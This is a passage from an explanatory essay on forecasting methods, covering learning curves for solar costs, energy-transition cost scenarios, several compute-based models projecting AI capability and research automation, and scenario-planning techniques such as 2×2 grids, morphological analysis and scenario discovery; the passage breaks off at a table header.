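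Suppose that cumulative production doubles every two years and the price falls by 23% with each doubling. The same data would also fit a price that falls by 12% a year regardless of production. To find out which description is right, one would need to check whether the price kept to its yearly trend when production grew much faster or slower than usual.

Such years are rare in the data, because cumulative production is a running total and one unusual year barely changes it. For example, the yearly growth of magnesium production had a standard deviation of 0.63, compared with 0.21 for cumulative production. For isopropyl alcohol, the standard deviations were 0.074 and 0.002. Solar production has been more uneven than most, which makes the part of the error that comes from misjudging ω about 15% smaller than it would be with perfectly steady growth.

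Lafond and colleagues tested Moore's law as well as Wright's law in their hindcasts on 51 products and technologies, estimating each law from five yearly changes. Wright's law did only slightly better, even though its forecasts used actual later production, which should have given it a considerable advantage. The difference was clearest in the longest-range forecasts, but there were few of these to compare. When one law predicted too high a price, the other usually did too, and by a similar amount.

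Production stayed close to its trend in most of these records, so knowing it in advance added little, and the near-tie isn't evidence that production is unimportant. The test also contains few cases like the slow solar scenario, where a projection would be most useful. An earlier study by Alberth tested forecasts over a given number of doublings of production instead of a given number of years, and found that Wright's law did far better than a time trend.

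Lafond and colleagues conclude that Moore's law is simpler than Wright's law and almost as accurate for an unconditional forecast, when production seems likely to keep growing as before. Using Wright's law there would require a separate forecast of production, which would have its own errors. They conclude that Wright's law is more useful for a conditional forecast, especially when somebody is deciding how much to produce.

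### Does production lower the price?

The historical ω can mislead a government that hopes to lower prices by buying solar modules, because cheaper modules also sell better. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out this objection using a model from the economist William Nordhaus. In the model, the price changes each year by

−a − b × (growth of production),

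where b is the true effect of production and a is progress that would happen anyway, such as better materials from other industries. Production grows each year by

d − ε × (change in price),

where ε measures how strongly buyers respond to the price and d is growth in demand for other reasons. All the changes are in logarithms. If growth is steady, a researcher who compares prices with cumulative production will find

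ω = −(a + bd) / (d + aε).

Suppose that production has no effect on the price, so b is zero. Let a be 0.121, ε be 1 and d be 0.197. The price then falls by 0.121 a year, and production grows by 0.197 + 0.121, or 0.318. The researcher finds an ω of −0.38, the same as the figure for solar modules. A government that relied on this estimate would buy millions of modules, but its purchases would not lower the price. The formula also shows that buyers' response to price is only one source of error. If a is zero, ω equals −b however strongly buyers respond, but if a is above zero, ω can differ from −b even when buyers ignore the price.

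In normal times, a and b are very hard to separate, for the same reason that Moore's and Wright's laws are. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer studied American military production in the Second World War, when the government ordered what its armies needed and cared much less about cost. Production rose steeply and then fell, so it did not simply track time. Ford, for instance, began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output dropped sharply the next spring, but the hours of work needed per car kept falling.

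The study published in 2022 as *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* used three sets of data: labour hours for 152 series on aircraft, ships and vehicles, unit costs for 523 military products, and price indices for branches of the War Department. A time trend unrelated to each product's own production accounted for about 33%, 60% and 54% of the fall in costs, respectively, and production experience accounted for most of the rest. The journal version also reports that both contributed in roughly similar proportions.

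This is good evidence that production can lower costs, but the even split is only a rough guide. The effect of experience varied widely between products. In the price indices, it disappeared when the researchers gave each branch its own time trend, though they had too little data to rule out the original estimate. Wartime factories also made large numbers of fairly fixed designs, while solar manufacturers keep changing theirs.

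If half the historical fall in solar prices came from production and half would have happened anyway, the fast scenario would stay the same, because its production grows as it did in the past. In the slow scenario, the median price would fall to 45% of today's instead of 68%. If production had no effect, the price would fall to 30% of today's in both scenarios. The projection is therefore least certain where production departs furthest from its historical trend. The error formula omits this uncertainty because it assumes Wright's law is true.

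Even the part of the fall in cost that tracks production need not come from workers and managers learning on the job. *Applying endogenous learning models in energy system optimization* (2021) notes that a curve with production as its only driver overstates learning by doing, because its estimate of production's effect includes any savings that came from research spending. Adding research spending as a second driver could correct this, but every extra driver adds a coefficient to estimate, and most cost records are short. In earlier tests, a formula that combined Moore's and Wright's laws forecast far worse than either law alone.

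### Three paths for the world's energy

Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, used Wright's law to estimate the cost of replacing fossil fuels. Their three scenarios run from 2021 to 2070. In each, the energy that people put to use grows by 2% a year. Each part of the economy also gets the same energy services in all three scenarios, so they differ only in how the world supplies those services.

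| Scenario | Initial growth of solar | Initial growth of wind | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Transition | 28% a year | 15% a year | largely gone by about 2050 |
| Slow Transition | 17% a year | 12% a year | largely gone by about 2070 |
| No Transition | 12% a year | 8% a year | still dominant for decades |

Over the previous 30 years, solar generation had grown an average of 44% a year and wind 23%, so even the Fast Transition starts below the long-run trend. In each scenario, growth slows as solar and wind take a larger share of the market. Storage grows alongside them. The Fast Transition includes enough batteries to hold a fifth of each day's solar and wind generation. It also includes a month's backup in fuels such as hydrogen, which factories would make with surplus electricity.

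For each scenario, Way and colleagues calculated cumulative production year by year and put it into the equation for Wright's law. They then simulated many possible cost paths, drawing new random shocks each time and allowing for error in ω. They did this for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers (the machines that make hydrogen). Oil, coal and gas needed a different model because their inflation-adjusted prices have shown no clear trend in 140 years. In that model, which is the same in every scenario, prices vary randomly but tend to return to their long-run average.

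To calculate the cost of the whole system from the cost of each technology, the researchers also had to track when each plant was built. A solar farm built in 2025 produces electricity at its 2025 cost until it retires, so falling prices lower the average cost of electricity only gradually. The researchers added up the costs of 14 technologies, including the electricity grid, and discounted future spending to get a single present cost for each simulated path.

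The projected costs span a wide range, with a 95% interval for solar electricity in 2050 of about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour in the Fast Transition. Even so, the Fast Transition has a lower expected total cost than the other scenarios. In 2050, its energy system is expected to cost $514 billion a year less than in the No Transition scenario, even though its grid costs about $140 billion a year more. Over the whole period, the expected saving is about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% and $5 trillion at 5%, before counting any benefit from less climate change. The Slow Transition saves less because the world keeps buying large amounts of fossil fuel for decades.

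Way and colleagues estimate about an 80% chance that the Fast Transition would be cheaper than No Transition. This estimate is conditional on the two deployment paths, which they do not try to forecast.

Fixing deployment in advance keeps the calculation simple, but it means deployment doesn't respond to prices. If solar power stays expensive in a simulation of the Fast Transition, the world still builds it on schedule. Way and colleagues acknowledge that people would switch to something cheaper, so the scenario's worst outcomes are probably too pessimistic. In the No Transition scenario, buyers keep neglecting solar power however cheap it gets. That makes it a rather artificial baseline, and some of the projected saving would probably happen without any policy, because buyers would choose solar power once it was cheap.

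Way and colleagues also answer the objection about causation. They accept that production and price affect each other, but argue that this doesn't matter for the Fast Transition because it roughly continues past growth. The forecast only requires that whatever mixture of causes linked production and price in the past continues to link them in the same way. This is convincing for the cost of the Fast Transition, at least until growth slows. It is less convincing for the comparison with the other scenarios, where production departs from its history much sooner. If solar power would get cheaper regardless of how much is built now, the world might do better to wait and build it later.

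They tested this by repeating the calculation with Moore's law, under which costs fall at the same rate no matter how much anyone builds. The Fast Transition was still the cheapest, and by a larger margin, because solar and wind costs kept falling after deployment had slowed. Waiting would still mean paying for decades of fossil fuel. So the case for a fast transition doesn't depend on whether production lowers costs, but building more solar power now will make it cheaper sooner only if production does lower costs.

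## How are AI capability projections built?

Most projections of AI capability use compute as the driver. The rule that links compute to capability is harder to work out than the rule for solar modules, because compute matters both for training and for the experiments that lead to better methods. Unlike solar modules, AI can also help with research to improve itself, and it earns money that companies can spend on more compute. The simplest projections leave out these feedback effects.

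### From compute to the time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues begin with two equations. The first is

Y = F(A × C),

where Y is the 50% time horizon, C is training compute and A is the multiplier from algorithmic progress, so that A × C is effective compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation comes from the economist Charles Jones's model of research and gives the speed at which methods improve:

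dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here E is experimental compute, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder it gets to improve methods that are already good.

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If methods have improved unusually fast, A^β is large and their growth slows down. If they have lagged behind, it speeds up. The growth rate therefore settles where A^β grows as fast as E^λ, which means that

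growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

Growth rates are again in logarithms. At the rate compute has been growing, half of this adjustment takes only months, so Whitfill and colleagues ignore the delay.

Let γ be the percentage rise in the time horizon that goes with a 1% rise in effective compute. The time horizon then grows at γ times the combined growth rate of C and A. If a company divides its compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both uses grow at the same rate g, and

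growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

As long as γ, λ and β stay constant, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take λ/β to be about 0.95, so the time horizon should grow roughly 0.9 times as fast as compute. At OpenAI, the time horizon and compute grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, which gives the prediction some support. The comparison is approximate because Whitfill and colleagues had to reconstruct OpenAI's compute from its tax filings and other estimates, and to guess which chips it used and how heavily.

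### Testing the rule on open models

The rule holds only if F is a power law, since otherwise γ would change as effective compute grew. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each developer trained its family's models in several sizes with nearly the same methods, so A is fixed within a family. If F is a power law, a plot of log time horizon against log training compute should be a straight line with the same slope for both families.

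For most of the 30 data points, the researchers inferred the time horizon from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They let each combination of family and benchmark have its own starting level but fitted a single slope to all of them. That slope accounted for 90.6% of the variation that the starting levels left unexplained (the partial R²).

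The points levelled off at the top, perhaps because Meta trained its small and large Llama models on the same amount of text, which left the largest short of data for their size. The researchers then replaced each model's compute with the amount a well-balanced training run would have needed to reach the same loss. This raised the R² to 0.949.

Larger models nearly always do better on benchmarks, so a high R² was likely from the start. The shared slope and the near-straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute are more informative. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and some curvature remains. The test also concerns only the first equation, so it can't show whether experimental compute drives better methods.

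### What a slowdown does

Suppose the time horizon would reach some milestone in four years at the present rate, but compute growth halves after two years. The growth of the time horizon halves too, so the remaining two years of progress take four, and the milestone arrives after six years. A milestone that was five years away arrives after eight. Halving compute growth delays each milestone by the time that was left when the slowdown began, so the most distant milestones are delayed the most.

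Under OpenAI's spending plan, compute growth slows from about 2028, which delays a one-month time horizon by seven years at 80% reliability but by only four at 50%. The delay is longer at 80% because an agent's 80% time horizon is always shorter than its 50% time horizon. It therefore reaches the one-month mark later, and more of the progress it needs falls in the period of slower compute growth.

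Whitfill and colleagues tested how much two of their assumptions matter. When they added human researchers as a second input and kept OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The shape of F matters much more. When they let γ fall as compute rises, as the remaining curvature suggests it might, the delay to a one-week time horizon grew from two years to seven. The delays in their main results may therefore be too short.

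A third assumption, that only experimental compute improves methods, could make the projection too slow. Under the second equation, adding a million researchers, human or artificial, would have no effect. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware.

Progress by early 2026 was much faster than either path projected, but this can't show whether compute growth is slowing, because the two paths hardly differ before 2028. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from o1's 39 minutes in December 2024, it would have reached about two and a half hours by early 2026. METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though on an enlarged set of tasks. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its two main forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, revised their estimates of the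 current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, such short doubling times would require compute to be growing at least one and a half times as fast as before. Otherwise, the link between compute and the time horizon has changed. Kokotajlo had suggested a possible reason for such a change in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Companies began rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning in 2024, but they can't keep up that pace once it uses most of their training compute. He therefore expected the time horizon's growth to fall back towards its long-run average. If it doesn't, a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability would arrive around mid-2027, before OpenAI's planned slowdown. The slowdown would then delay only the milestones for longer time horizons and higher reliability.

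### Compute anchors and the first feedback models

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes three plausible courses for AI progress until 2030. Progress could slow down, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. Whitfill and colleagues can project a slowdown or a steady pace by changing the compute path. A modeller who wants to project the acceleration has to let AI affect the factors that drive its own progress.

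Some later models grew out of Cotra's (2020) *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, which estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated the compute needed for training by comparison with the human brain. Her estimates varied widely, so she spread her probability over several of them and kept 10% for the possibility that they were all far too low. She then projected spending on the largest training run, compute per dollar and algorithmic progress, and multiplied the three to get the effective compute available each year. The probability that transformative AI would be affordable by a given year was the probability she had assigned to training requirements no larger than that year's effective compute. Her median estimate for when it would become affordable was 2050.

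Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that treating compute as the main bottleneck gives forecasters something concrete to measure. Forecasters can also replace one part of the calculation without redoing the rest. For example, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* uses a different method to estimate the compute requirement and lets users adjust all four components of the calculation.

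Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast was most wrong about algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that she underestimated the growth of effective compute. A passage from it, quoted in a discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, says that her estimates of spending and compute per dollar were good, but that algorithms improved by 200% a year instead of the 30% she assumed. Over ten years, 30% annual growth multiplies effective compute by 14, and 200% multiplies it by 59,000. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and later research found that the rate of improvement can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

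In Cotra's calculation, AI doesn't affect the three trends. Tom Davidson added that effect in his 2023 Full Takeoff Model. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* post, he kept Cotra's method for the compute requirement but divided AI research, on both software and hardware, into many tasks. In the model, AI can do 20% of these tasks at one level of effective compute and all of them at a higher level. Each newly automated task adds to research effort, which improves algorithms. Better algorithms raise effective compute, so AI can do more tasks.

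The gap between the 20% and 100% levels determines how abrupt the change is. If the gap is small, AI goes from a useful assistant to a complete replacement for researchers within a few steps of scaling. With Davidson's own parameters, the model gave 2040 as the date for AI that can do almost everything people can, but newer data on compute and algorithms move that date to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

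### GATE

*GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, in which the feedback comes mainly through investment. As AI does more of the economy's work, output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. Users set parameters and the model calculates how much the world invests, whereas users of Whitfill and colleagues' model enter a compute path themselves.

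Research in GATE follows nearly the same equation as before. The yearly growth of software efficiency S is

θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ,

where I is spending on software research, θ sets the overall productivity of research and φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Hardware efficiency has an equation of the same form. Better software makes every existing chip more useful, while better hardware helps only with chips that companies buy afterwards.

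Next, the model converts the largest training run into a share of work that AI can do. The share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, from a starting level to 100%. Suppose AI does 10% of tasks at 10^30 FLOP and all of them at 10^36. At 10^33, halfway along the logarithmic scale, it does 55%. If the rise began only at 10^33, AI would still do 10% of tasks there and would take on the other 90% over the next thousandfold increase in compute. Developers can also let a trained model work longer on each problem. In one of the paper's examples, using 100 times as much compute to run the model has about the same effect as using ten times as much to train it, up to a limit.

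Finally, an imaginary planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips and research to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner knows in advance how much work each amount of compute will automate, so it starts investing long before the investment pays off. Epoch AI's researchers chose a planner to avoid modeling competition between companies, which they acknowledge is a serious simplification.

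The model's results are extreme. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the blog post that announced the model, says investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. During automation, the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its usual rate of 3% a year. With the default parameters, the planner immediately spends a fifth of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, on AI. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives the default growth rate for 2027 as 23% and says this is extremely unlikely to be correct.

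These figures are useful mainly for showing what the planner leaves out. Real investors don't know whether AI will ever do all jobs, and a company that pays for research shares the benefits with its competitors. GATE has optional additions that account for both factors, which reduces investment. In the version with uncertainty, the planner starts with several possible automation curves that are the same at first, but some level off before AI can do everything. The planner can rule out a curve only after training a large enough model.

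GATE also leaves out possible shortages of training data and the need for robots, both of which could slow automation. It leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would add to growth. The compute needed for full automation is among its most important and least certain parameters. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* post, AI matches people at nearly everything in 2034 under GATE's median parameters.

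### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, known for its earlier scenario *AI 2027*, released its forecasting model in December 2025. In this model, AI speeds up research at a leading AI company, which in turn produces better AI. The first milestone is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. The next is an AI that can match the best human researchers, followed eventually by superintelligence.

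The inputs include projected paths for the company's compute and human workforce, which don't depend on how capable its AI becomes. From these, the model calculates the company's research effort. Software engineers and AI coders write the experiments, and the company needs compute to run them, so faster coding helps less as compute becomes the bottleneck. The value of the experiments also depends on what the modellers call research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Research effort improves algorithms through the same kind of equation that Whitfill and colleagues use, with research effort in place of experimental compute. Better algorithms make the company's AI better at coding and, later, at choosing and learning from experiments.

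Whether this loop speeds up or slows down depends on how fast AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows and how fast further algorithmic improvements get harder to find. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research takes less time than the last, even without extra compute.

If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take a little over three years. If each takes 1.2 times as long, they take 26 years. The median ratio with Lifland's parameters is 1.2, while the central value in the group's previous model was 0.7. The ratio is below 1 in 38% of his simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. These figures hold compute fixed, but compute grows in the full model, so superintelligence can arrive much sooner than the 26 years suggests.

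Most parameters have probability distributions. The modellers draw a value from each, run the model, record when it reaches each milestone, and repeat this many times. With Lifland's parameters, the median date for the automated coder was late 2030. He then moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. His 10th percentile was mid-2027 and his 90th was 2085. The late tail is much longer because compute and the workforce grow more slowly in later decades of the simulations, so if AI needs somewhat more progress than expected, the wait can be very long. For this reason, the AI Futures Project expects that apparent delays could make its forecasts less certain.

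### The parameter that moved the date by 21 years

The modellers first extrapolated METR's time horizon to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder needs. They had to judge what time horizon would be enough and whether successive doublings would get easier. Lifland's central estimate was about 125 years of human work, while Kokotajlo's was three years. If every doubling took 5.5 months, this disagreement alone would separate their forecast dates by about two and a half years.

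Projections depend even more on whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, reports that changing this parameter could move the projected arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. For example, if the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. With a constant four-month doubling time, it would have grown about a thousandfold by then.

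The modellers argue that an infinite time horizon makes sense because, if AI eventually outperforms people on tasks of every length, no finite time horizon will describe it. They conclude that the trend must rise sharply at some point. A physicist who reads the AI Futures Project's blog objected that AI could be superhuman with a finite time horizon, since no one works for 200 years. Chess programs have kept improving steadily long after overtaking the best human players, without becoming infinitely good.

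The objection is right that superhuman coding doesn't require an infinite time horizon, but doublings may still get easier, since an agent that can recover from its own mistakes may find a two-year task only slightly harder than a one-year task. There is little evidence either way. Kokotajlo calculated that an exponential trend would delay the automated coder by five years, to 2034, if he left his other parameters unchanged. With the faster doubling time seen since 2024, it would arrive in 2030.

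By early 2026, Kokotajlo had reduced the time horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. The AI Futures Project reported that this change and the shorter doubling times brought his median for the automated coder forward to mid-2028. Lifland's median moved to mid-2030.

Later that year, the group added two other ways to estimate the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put the uplift at 2 and guessed that an automated coder would correspond to about 20. If the uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, it takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, to rise from 1 to 19. All the methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, but he chose the parameters for each and already had a date in mind. The main advantage of uplift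 is that people disagree less about what level would be enough. But uplift is hard to measure, and estimates from companies' own employees are probably too high.

### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Kwa wanted to know whether its conclusions depended on so much detail. His version has eight and doesn't use the time horizon at all. Let f be the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so L researchers do the work of L/(1 − f). Software efficiency S then improves at the rate

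dS/dt = [L/(1 − f)]^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β),

where C is compute, and α and ζ measure how much labour and compute contribute. As S and C grow, f rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it.

When AI does half the tasks, each researcher is twice as productive, and when it does 99%, each is 100 times as productive. But if α, the exponent on labour, is 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's range, a hundredfold increase in effective labour makes research only 2.5 times as fast. If ζ, the exponent on compute, is 0.7 and compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as Kwa assumes until 2029, extra compute produces the same speedup in under 17 months.

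The median date for 99% automation is in 2032. This date depends most on β and on how much effective compute AI needs to take over more tasks. Kwa assumes that automating 73% of tasks takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute as automating half. He also assumes that software and compute together grow about 13-fold a year in early 2026. At that rate, going from half to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years.

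Kwa chose mostly cautious assumptions. His model has no superhuman research taste and no accelerating time horizon, and some human work always remains. It still projects transformative results by 2035, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the most contentious parts of the AI Futures Model. Kwa expects any reasonable model to project superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it down.

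That is probably too strong. His parameters are educated guesses, many borrowed from similar models, so some agreement between the models is to be expected. METR's note also acknowledges that the model probably can't be tested on past data, because AI did too little research before 2025 for the main effect to be visible.

### When a projection becomes a forecast again

In the earlier notation, a projection is p(Y | K, X = x). Whitfill and colleagues can choose the path x because compute in their model doesn't depend on the time horizon. In a model with feedback, the driver also depends on the outcome. In GATE, for instance, compute depends on output, which depends on how much work AI already does, so a modeler can't freely choose the path of compute without removing the feedback.

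The modeller chooses parameters instead, and the model produces the driver and the outcome together. If the parameters are fixed, the result is still conditional, p(Y | K, θ), where θ stands for the chosen values. In GATE's documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as "conditional forecasts" and says they aren't its own forecasts of AI's development. Averaging over a probability distribution for θ turns the result into a forecast, just as weighting the solar projections by the probability of each path would.

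Most of these models are somewhere in between, because they calculate some drivers and assume others.

| Model | What the modeller assumes | What the model calculates | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | a path for compute | algorithmic progress, time horizon | projection |
| Cotra | trends in spending, chips and algorithms; probabilities for the compute requirement | when transformative AI becomes affordable | forecast, if the trends are best guesses |
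| *GATE* | fixed parameters | investment, compute, automation, economic growth | projection |
| AI Futures Model | paths for compute and human labour; distributions for other parameters | research effort, dates of milestones | forecast, given those paths |

Even when every parameter has a distribution, the average covers only the possibilities that the equations allow. The AI Futures Project's previous model predicted that a somewhat stronger version of the automated coder would arrive about five years earlier. Roughly two of those years came from changing the model's estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can code on its own, and another came from adding experimental compute as an input. The group says that such changes to the model affected its views more than new evidence did. Lifland and Kokotajlo therefore have good reason to adjust the results by judgement, though this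 makes the adjusted dates partly expert opinion.

A feedback model can still produce a projection for a particular policy. *GATE* describes how a user could cap the size of training runs to represent regulation. The model's planner would then reallocate the money and chips that the cap frees up, perhaps to running existing models more widely. Entering a lower compute path into Whitfill and colleagues' model shows how much later the milestones would arrive, but not how investors would respond to the limit.

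## How are scenarios chosen?

A model can calculate the results of any path its drivers might take, but a government or company can plan around only a few, so someone has to choose them. Most procedures build scenarios by combining drivers. Analysts can also start from a plan and look for conditions in which it fails, or write one story in detail.

### Crossing two drivers

The strategist Herman Kahn made scenarios well known in the 1950s and 1960s with step-by-step accounts of how a nuclear war might start. Pierre Wack brought them into business planning at the oil company Shell. Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that planning from forecasts had worked reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but forecasting errors had since become more frequent and sometimes enormous.

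The best-known procedure from this tradition is a grid of two drivers. Planners list everything that might shape the outcome, rank the list by importance and uncertainty, and pick the top two drivers. Each driver becomes an axis with two extremes, which gives four combinations, and the planners write a story for each. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, report that researchers call this the standard approach, although its users interpret it in quite different ways.

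For AI, the drivers might be compute growth, algorithmic progress and regulation. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. It also reports that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which amounts to 2.8-fold algorithmic progress a year. In the scenarios, compute could keep quadrupling each year or only double, algorithmic progress could stay at 2.8-fold or drop to 1.3-fold, and regulation could be light or include a strict cap on the size of training runs.

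If the planners rank compute and regulation highest, the grid leaves out algorithmic progress. But effective compute grows 5.6-fold a year when compute doubles and algorithms keep improving at the old rate, and 5.2-fold when compute quadruples and algorithmic progress slows. AI could therefore improve faster in a "slow" scenario than in a "fast" one, and the grid would not show this. The grid also includes a scenario in which training compute quadruples every year under a strict cap, which makes little sense.

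FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty* attributes the grid to Global Business Network, a consultancy that former Shell planners helped to found, though people often credit Shell. Wack disliked scenarios of this kind. The consultancy Rohrbeck Heger quotes his complaint that most of them only put numbers on obvious uncertainties, such as whether oil would cost $20 or $40 a barrel. He wanted planners to look first for "predetermined elements", events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences are still to come. Futurescreening's 2015 summary of research on Wack's papers explains that finding these elements uncovers the real uncertainties.

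Companies order chips and build data centres years in advance, and the two compute paths that Whitfill and colleagues compared hardly differ before 2028. A planner who followed Wack might treat compute as nearly settled until then and concentrate on algorithms and regulation.

### Striking out combinations

Morphological analysis allows more than two drivers. The analyst lists the possible states of each driver, writes out every combination and removes the inconsistent ones. With three drivers and two states each, the AI example has eight combinations.

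| Compute, yearly growth | Algorithmic progress, yearly | Regulation | Effective compute, yearly growth | Keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.8-fold | light | 11-fold | yes |
| 4-fold | 1.3-fold | light | 5.2-fold | yes |
| 4-fold | 2.8-fold | cap | – | no |
| 4-fold | 1.3-fold | cap | – | no |
| 2-fold | 2.8-fold | light | 5.6-fold | doubtful |
| 2-fold | 2.8-fold | cap | 5.6-fold | doubtful |
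| 2-fold | 1.3-fold | light | 2.6-fold | yes |
| 2-fold | 1.3-fold | cap | 2.6-fold | yes |

The doubtful rows combine slow compute growth with fast algorithmic progress. Hobbs and colleagues cite one analysis in which the most important recent innovations bring little benefit until developers use them in large models, which suggests that algorithmic progress would slow along with compute growth. They also cite a prediction that limits on compute would make little difference. An analyst who removes these rows takes a side on an open research question, and readers can't tell this from the finished scenarios alone.

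In practice, analysts check pairs of driver states, because one incompatible pair rules out every combination that contains it. This saves no work with three two-state drivers, but with nine there are 512 combinations and only 144 pairs to check. Each incompatible pair rules out 128 of those combinations.

The British government used this method for the first version of its AI scenarios, in 2023. *AI Scenarios 2030* (Government Office for Science, 2026) describes how the office's staff, with help from more than 70 experts, defined five critical uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. Checking each extreme against the others left 13, and the experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. They weren't voting on what was likely, so the two slow-progress scenarios among the five in the 2026 edition don't imply a 40% chance of slow AI progress.

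The 2026 edition keeps most of this framework and adds the effect on jobs as a sixth uncertainty. Even the lowest capability score means AI much better than that of 2026, so no scenario has progress stopping. The Government Office for Science also generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely used. It concedes that laws, costs or public distrust could keep use low even if AI became very capable, but none of its five scenarios explores this. Such gaps can be hard to spot because the method starts from a list of every combination and so looks exhaustive.

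### How one event changes the odds of another

Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised in the 1960s, estimates how likely a combination of events is, whereas morphological analysis only classes it as possible or impossible. Experts give each event a probability, then judge what that probability would become if each of the other events happened. A computer picks an event at random, uses a draw weighted by its probability to determine whether it happens, adjusts the probabilities of the remaining events and moves on to the next. After thousands of runs, the combinations that come up most often can serve as scenarios.

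Suppose experts see a 30% chance that governments cap training runs and a 40% chance that compute growth slows. They also think that a cap would raise the chance of a slowdown to 90%. The chance of a slowdown without a cap must then be 19%, because

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.19 ≈ 0.4.

An expert who put it at 35% would imply an overall chance of about 52%, and would have to revise one of the answers. This consistency check is useful even if nobody runs the simulation. The figures also imply a 3% chance of a cap with fast compute growth, a combination that the morphological table rules out. That seems more sensible than zero, since companies might evade the cap.

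The disadvantage is the number of judgements required. Nine events need 72 conditional probabilities and 25 events need 600, and few experts have a considered view on so many. The Government Office for Science uses a simpler version, with tables that describe in words how a high or low value of one uncertainty would affect the others. For example, higher capability tends to reduce international cooperation by encouraging an arms race. These tables help writers keep a scenario coherent, but writers can't calculate probabilities from them.

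### Working backwards from a failure

Scenario discovery, which researchers at RAND developed, starts with a plan. The analyst decides what would count as failure, chooses a range for each uncertain parameter and runs a model thousands of times with different values. An algorithm then searches for simple conditions that cover most of the failures and few of the successes, and those conditions become the scenario.

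Suppose a government needs three years to set up a licensing system for AI, and the plan fails if AI's time horizon passes a month of human work (167 hours) before then. METR measured a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that a 1% rise in effective compute goes with a 0.45% rise in the time horizon, so going from 12 hours to a month would take about 350 times as much effective compute. The plan therefore fails if effective compute grows more than about sevenfold a year.

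If compute growth and algorithmic progress each range evenly from 1-fold (no change) to 5-fold a year, the plan fails in 57% of cases. The algorithm might return the condition that both rates exceed 2. This condition covers 89% of the failures, and the plan fails in 90% of the cases that meet it. If both rates must exceed 2.5, the plan fails in 99% of the cases that meet the condition, but the condition covers only 68% of the failures. The analyst has to choose between a condition that predicts failure more reliably and one that covers more of the failures.

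These percentages depend on the ranges the analyst picked, so none of them is a probability of failure. The example also treats the two rates as independent, while in Whitfill and colleagues' model algorithmic progress depends on compute. Still, the government learns what to watch for, which it might not have learned from a grid. The method works only where there is a model to run, and it can't find a failure that the model leaves out, such as a court striking down the licensing law.

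### The OECD's four scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues built their scenarios around one question, how fast AI will improve between 2025 and 2030. They reviewed the literature, interviewed nine experts and asked a wider expert group to review the results. They also extrapolated METR's time horizons to make the scenarios concrete.

| Scenario | Assumed growth in task length | Software tasks by mid-2030 | Historical analogue |
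|---|---|---|---|
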